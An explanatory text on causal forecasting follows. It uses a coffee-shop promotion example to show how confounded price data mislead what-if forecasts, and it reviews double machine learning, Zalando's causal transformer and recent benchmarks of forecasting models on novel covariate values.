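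Meyer and colleagues point out that such scores mix two abilities, forecasting from the target's past and using covariates. A model that uses a promotion calendar well but misjudges the ordinary level of sales will still rank low. For the coffee shop, TiRex could forecast the eleven days without a promotion better than an older network and still miss most of the jump in sales during the Thursday-to-Saturday promotion.

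## Planned actions and what-if forecasts

In the backtests so far, shops had already chosen their promotions by their usual methods. A manager who is still deciding wants to know how many packets the coffee shop would sell on the second Thursday with and without a 20% discount. An analyst can produce both figures with any model that accepts known-future covariates, by running it once with the discount in the calendar and once without. Each run is a what-if forecast. Whether the difference between the two forecasts equals the effect of the discount depends on how the shop chose its past promotion dates.

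### Observed prices and chosen prices

A plain forecasting model learns what sales were like on past days when the price was low. The manager wants to know what sales would be if the shop set the price low. In symbols, the model estimates the first of these distributions and the manager needs the second:

$$p(y_{T+1:T+H} \mid y_{1:T},\, z_{1:T},\, z_{T+1:T+H}), \qquad p(y_{T+1:T+H} \mid y_{1:T},\, z_{1:T},\, \mathrm{do}(z_{T+1:T+H})).$$

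The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the do-operator to mark values that someone sets regardless of the circumstances that usually lead to them. *Causal Forecasting for Pricing* (Schultz, Stephan and colleagues, 2023) uses it to describe the problem of forecasting demand to choose discounts at the fashion retailer Zalando.

Suppose the coffee shop's manager hears about things that are missing from the sales record, such as a rival's leaflet. Half of all days look weak, and at full price the shop sells 80 packets on them. The other half look strong, with 120 packets. A discount adds 40 packets on any day. The manager tries to prop up sales by discounting 80% of the weak days but only 20% of the strong ones. In 100 days the record then contains:

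| Expected demand | Days with discount | Average sales | Days without | Average sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 40 | 120 | 10 | 80 |
| Strong | 10 | 160 | 40 | 120 |
| All | 50 | 128 | 50 | 112 |

Discounted days average only 16 packets more than the others, although each discount added 40. The manager's expectation is a confounder, meaning it influences both price and sales. A longer record would not help, since the gap would still be 16 after 10,000 days.

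The error can reverse the decision on whether to discount. A packet sells for €5, or €4 with the discount, so the plain forecasts imply takings of €560 without the discount and €512 with it. True average sales are 100 packets without the discount and 140 with it, which bring in €500 and €560. A shop that runs its promotions in its busiest weeks has the opposite problem, because its sales record overstates the effect of discounts.

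### When the plain forecast is still right

If the manager keeps choosing dates in the same way, 128 packets is the right forecast for a discounted day. A discount in the calendar is a sign that the manager expects weak demand, and the plain model's forecast correctly reflects this. A forecast of 140 would be right for a discount on a randomly chosen day, but here it would be 12 packets too high on average.

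The table gives root mean squared errors in packets, assuming that daily noise has a standard deviation of 10. The causal forecast is 140 with a discount and 100 without.

| How the shop chooses future dates | Plain forecast | Causal forecast |
|---|---|---|
| By the manager's usual rule | 18.9 | 22.4 |
| By tossing a coin | 25.4 | 22.4 |

The plain forecast therefore suits a shop ordering stock for a calendar made in the usual way. It fails when the shop uses it to choose the calendar, because the dates then follow a new rule. A shop can make this change without noticing, for instance by letting software pick the price with the best what-if forecast.

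### Train tickets that seem to sell better at higher prices

Crasson, Nabet and Lécuyer (2024), in *Training and Evaluating Causal Forecasting Models for Time-Series*, found this problem in a record of about 300,000 trains. Rail operators charge more when they expect high demand. LightGBM and a modified Temporal Fusion Transformer both forecast daily ticket sales accurately at the prices operators had charged. But when Crasson and colleagues raised every price for one train by 30%, both models forecast higher sales. Across the test trains, moving to the next possible price raised forecast demand in 13% of cases for LightGBM and 28% for the transformer.

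The models had the route, the departure date and the time left before departure, which account for much of how operators set prices. In theory, a flexible model with every input that the operators use would learn the true effect of price from unlimited data. But in a finite record, nearly all busy trains are expensive, so the model has few examples of a busy train at a low price. Training methods that shrink weak coefficients make this worse, because the estimated price effect can then include sales that are due to something else. Statisticians call this regularisation bias.

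### Tossing a coin, or modelling the manager

The most reliable remedy is to randomise. If the coffee shop tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to discount, the manager's expectations can't influence the price, and the difference between the two groups of days measures the effect of the discount. With 40 days in each group, the estimate has a standard error of about 5 packets. If the manager also notes whether each day looks weak or strong, and the shop discounts half the days of each type at random, eight days in each group give the same precision. The drawback is that the shop sometimes charges a price it would not have chosen.

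Without an experiment, the analyst can model the manager's decisions, provided that the manager's expectations are on record. Double machine learning does this in three steps, here with the figures from the example:

1. One model predicts sales without knowing the price. For a weak day it predicts 0.8 × 120 + 0.2 × 80 = 112 packets.
2. Another model predicts the discount. For a weak day it predicts a probability of 0.8.
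3. A final model relates the surprises in sales to the surprises in the discount.

On a weak day with a discount, sales are 8 packets above their predicted value and the discount is 0.2 above its predicted value. On a weak day without a discount, sales are 32 packets below prediction and the discount is 0.8 below. Dividing the sales difference by the discount difference gives 40 packets in both cases, which is the true effect, and strong days give the same result. Microsoft researchers built this method into forecasting software early on, as Goldman and Quistorff (2018) describe in *Pricing Engine*.

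The method fails if the manager's reasons for discounting were never written down, because the analyst then can't separate weak days from strong ones. It also fails if the manager discounts every weak day and no strong day, because the discount then always matches its prediction, leaving the final model no variation from which to estimate the discount's effect.

### Causal forecasting at Zalando

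Schultz and colleagues combined this method with transformers. Their outcome model forecasts demand $\tilde{y}$ without seeing the planned discount, their treatment model forecasts the discount $\tilde{d}$, and their effect model estimates the price elasticity $\epsilon$. For a planned discount $d$, the forecast is

$$\hat{y} = \tilde{y}\left(\frac{1-d}{1-\tilde{d}}\right)^{\epsilon}.$$

If the outcome model predicts 120 sales, the treatment model predicts a 10% discount and the effect model predicts an elasticity of −1.5, the forecast for a 20% discount is 120 × (0.8/0.9)^−1.5 ≈ 143 sales. The effect model can output only negative elasticities, so a deeper discount never lowers the forecast.

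They first tested the design on about 4,500 simulated articles, for which they knew the effect of price. The simulated retailer cut the price when an article was selling too slowly to clear its stock, so discounts coincided with weak demand, as in the coffee example. The table gives mean absolute errors for forecasts under the retailer's own pricing rule, for forecasts at discounts the researchers set between 0% and 50%, and for the estimated effect of price.

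| Model | Retailer's own rule | Discounts set by the researchers | Price effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | 11.5 | 16.3 | 45.8 |
| Causal forecaster | 10.0 | 12.4 | 25.0 |
| Causal forecaster without the treatment model | 11.0 | 20.5 | 89.1 |

The causal forecaster's error was 24% lower than the plain transformer's at discounts the researchers set. Without the treatment model, which predicts the retailer's decisions, it did much worse than the plain transformer. This suggests that predicting those decisions is essential.

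The second test used real sales in Cyber Week, when Zalando offers far deeper discounts than usual. Schultz and colleagues trained each model twice, once on the full record and once with other weeks in place of earlier Cyber Weeks and the weeks on either side of them. The error measure in the table gives more weight to expensive articles.

| Cyber Week | Causal, full record | Plain, full record | Causal, weeks replaced | Plain, weeks replaced |
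|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 61.9 | 57.3 | 63.6 | 63.2 |
| 2020 | 62.5 | 57.4 | 65.9 | 88.1 |
| 2022 | 60.0 | 54.7 | 61.5 | 80.0 |

When the data included earlier Cyber Weeks, the causal forecaster's error was 8% to 10% higher than the plain transformer's in every test. Without them, its error was about a quarter lower in 2020 and 2022 and about the same in 2019. This is good evidence that the causal design handles unfamiliar discounts better, but weaker evidence about the effect of a discount, because Zalando chose the discounts and customers may shop more in Cyber Week for other reasons.

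### Why a backtest can pick the wrong model

Crasson and colleagues found the same trade-off with train tickets. At observed prices, LightGBM had the lowest root mean squared error, 0.687, against 0.722 for a causal version of their transformer. To score predictions of price effects, they compared sales just before and just after a train's price changed, correcting for the day of the week. If demand otherwise changes smoothly, the jump in sales is the effect of the price. By this measure, the causal transformer's root mean squared error was 36% below the plain transformer's.

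The gain does not appear in the mean absolute error, which was 0.127 for the causal transformer and 0.126 for the plain one. The causal model seems to avoid large mistakes without being more accurate on a typical price change. The test also has a weakness, since an operator may change a price in response to a jump in demand.

Iyer (2026), in *Testing World Models on Actions They Have Never Seen*, tested whether forecast accuracy is a safe guide for choosing a model. Iyer generated shop records in which the true effect of every plan was known, then trained 25 versions of three kinds of model on each. The versions that forecast the shops' own plans better also tended to do better on plans the shops had never tried, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.66 (1 would be perfect agreement). Among versions of a single neural network, however, the correlation could be negative. It was as low as −0.69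 where shops planned promotions for strong weeks, although it was only −0.05 in one setting with still more of this planning. The network that learns a shop's habits best may also learn the confounded effect best.

### Values the record has never shown

Randomising doesn't help with forecasts for discounts deeper than any the shop has tried. Those forecasts still depend on the response shape built into the model, and tree models can't extrapolate.

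*WhatIf-Bench* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, October 2026) measures how well models handle such values. It takes 100 realistic series from simulators of a data centre, a power grid, road traffic and a water network, then adds covariates whose effects are written as formulas, so the right answer is known for any covariate value. In each task, the history contains up to 64 events that move one to five covariates away from their usual settings, and the model forecasts the target during one more event. That event either repeats covariate values from a past event or goes beyond all of them. Combining these choices with different event and history lengths gives 37,665 tasks.

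The events occur regardless of the target's values, so there is no confounding and the benchmark tests only whether models learn an effect and extend it. The table gives skill scores relative to a forecast that repeats the last observed value.

| Model | Repeated values | Unseen values |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (language model) | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (language model) | 84.3% | 42.6% |
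| TS-ICL (pretrained forecasting model) | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost (trees) | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 49.0% | −6.7% |

The fall in skill looks larger when measured by remaining error. Claude Opus 4.8's error more than tripled, from 15% of the baseline's to 50%, and TS-ICL's almost quadrupled. The pretrained model t0-gamma, a recent version of t0, fell less than TS-ICL. It scored 77.3% on repeated values, and its overall score implies about 44% on unseen ones. XGBoost and linear regression received only the covariates for each time step, without past values of the target, so a better-prepared regression might narrow the gap.

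The language models received the numbers as text with neutral names such as "covariate 1", so they could not use knowledge of roads or water pipes. They also took several minutes per series, while most pretrained forecasting models took less than half a second. Newer language models have appeared since, so these scores don't show the best that language models can do now.

Moving more covariates at once made no clear difference on repeated values, but it hurt every model on unseen ones. On unseen values, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 75% with one covariate, but 19% and 15% with five. With five, t0-gamma scored 27% and linear regression scored −50%. Part of the explanation is that each event moves all its covariates together, in directions that push the target the same way. This makes their separate effects hard to tell apart, as when a price cut always coincides with a display,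 and a model needs those separate effects only when it forecasts for values that are not in the record.

More past events help with that separation. On unseen values, Claude Opus 4.8 rose from 24% to 58% as the number of past events grew, Chronos-2 from 6% to 35%, and linear regression from −27% to 9%. On repeated values, most models did about as well with very few events as with many.

The unseen values are much further outside the historical range than a typical shop's plans would be. Past events multiply a covariate by at most 8, and for covariates that raise the target, the new event's multiple exceeds the largest past one by 5 to 12. Some formulas also grow extremely fast. In the traffic tasks, multiplying the cars' acceleration setting by 8 adds about 13,000 seconds to the average delay, and multiplying it by 15 adds about 29 million seconds, or eleven months. Real roads don't behave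 like that, and few forecasters would predict it from the history. The fall in skill is therefore probably larger than a shop should expect when it raises a discount from 20% to 25%.

### Three kinds of novelty

*CovNovBench*, a benchmark published by Pan, Selvam and colleagues in November 2026, distinguishes three ways in which a plan can be new to a series. A plan is "out of support" when a numerical covariate leaves its past range, as when a shop that has never discounted by more than 20% plans a 40% discount. A "policy switch" replaces one kind of action with another, such as a discount with a buy-one-get-one-free offer. A "policy onset" is the first action of any kind, such as a product's first promotion.

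Pan and colleagues tested six models without further training: Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5, Moirai-1.1, TabPFN-TS, TabICL-v2 and ApolloPFN. The 88,476 series come from simulated tumours under radiotherapy and chemotherapy, German river gauges, and intensive-care records with real or simulated treatments. In 52 of 54 comparisons, a model's error was higher with a novel plan than with a familiar one on the same dataset. The two exceptions were TimesFM-2.5 and Moirai-1.1 on policy switches in the simulated treatments. The table shows the results for Chronos-2, with errors divided by the typical size of a one-step change in the history.

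| Dataset | Familiar plan | Out of support | Policy switch | Policy onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated tumours | 0.54 | 0.70 | 1.92 | 30.83 |
| River flow | 1.06 | 1.90 (moderate), 5.41 (extreme) | – | – |
| Blood pressure, real treatments | 0.80 | – | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| Simulated outcome and treatments | 1.55 | – | 1.59 | 2.77 |

When a tumour was first treated, Chronos-2 predicted the direction of the daily change correctly only 37% of the time, worse than guessing. The patient's record up to then showed only untreated growth, and the model probably extended it. No method that relies on that record alone could do much better.

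There are three reasons to be cautious about the figure of 30.83. An untreated tumour probably changes smoothly from day to day, which makes the divisor small and the scaled error large. The first-treatment series also differ in other ways from those with familiar plans, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of novelty. Finally, Pan and colleagues ran each model once and reported no error bars.

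Only some of the data involve actions that someone chose. Nobody sets a river's upstream flow, and rain can raise the water at both gauges. Doctors give drugs to raise blood pressure when it is low, so the real treatment records are as confounded as the coffee shop's. In both cases, the benchmark measures how well a model forecasts what happened under unusual inputs, which may differ from what would happen if someone imposed those inputs.

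When a product has never been promoted before, the obvious source of information is promotions of other products. Pan and colleagues suggest retrieving series that already include the new action, or describing the action in words, as can be done with events. The coffee shop could put all its coffees into one group in Chronos-2, but the benchmark tested each series on its own, so it didn't test this approach.

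### From simulated effects to real decisions

Simulations are very useful for testing what-if forecasts because the tester knows what would have happened under a plan that nobody carried out. But the tester also chooses how outcomes respond to the plan, and that choice can determine which model performs best.

Iyer's generated shops show this. In one set, the gain from a deeper discount gradually flattens. In another, with a kinked response, discounts up to 10% have no effect, then sales rise in a straight line until the discount reaches 40%. Iyer gave three models the same rules about prices, for instance that sales never fall as a discount deepens. The table gives the factor by which each model typically misjudged the change in sales under an untried plan, where 1 is perfect.

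| Model with price rules | Flattening response | Kinked response |
|---|---|---|
| Log-linear regression | 1.19 | 1.49 |
| Neural network | 1.31 | 1.35 |
| LightGBM | 1.80 | 1.63 |

The regression did best when its formula could match the response, and the network did best when no formula could match it. A shop that doesn't know its response curve therefore can't tell from such a table which model to use.

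Results on real sales also differed from the simulations. Iyer removed all discounts deeper than 30% from the training data of an American-style grocery dataset covering 77 stores, then scored forecasts for weeks with such discounts and no other promotion. The price rules lowered the network's error from 0.63 to 0.56, which supports the simulated finding. But plain LightGBM had a lower error, 0.53, and the regression with the rules had a much higher one, 1.26. These are errors in total sales, because no one knows how much each real discount added. The stores had also chosen these discounts themselves.

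Past price changes don't always show how price affects sales. Iyer's *Auditing World-Model Explanations in Retail Forecasting* (2026) estimated how sales responded over eight weeks when a store's regular prices moved away from those of neighbouring stores. The slope was −0.33. The same method gave −0.26 for false dates, on which no price change had begun, so most of the apparent response could be an artefact of the method.

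Simulations are more useful for ruling models out than for confirming that they work. If a model can't reproduce an effect that appears clearly and without confounding in its simulated history, a shop has little reason to trust it with a messier record. A good score shows only that the model can recover the kinds of effect that the simulation contains.

The shop has to try the action on randomly chosen days to learn what its own customers would do. In Iyer's simulations, random promotions in 5% of the product-weeks helped every model only a little. LightGBM's typical factor fell from 2.4 to 2.3 in the shops with a flattening response. The random discounts were between 10% and 40%, but the plans to forecast included 50% and 60%. A shop considering 40% off would need to include some days at 40% in its test.
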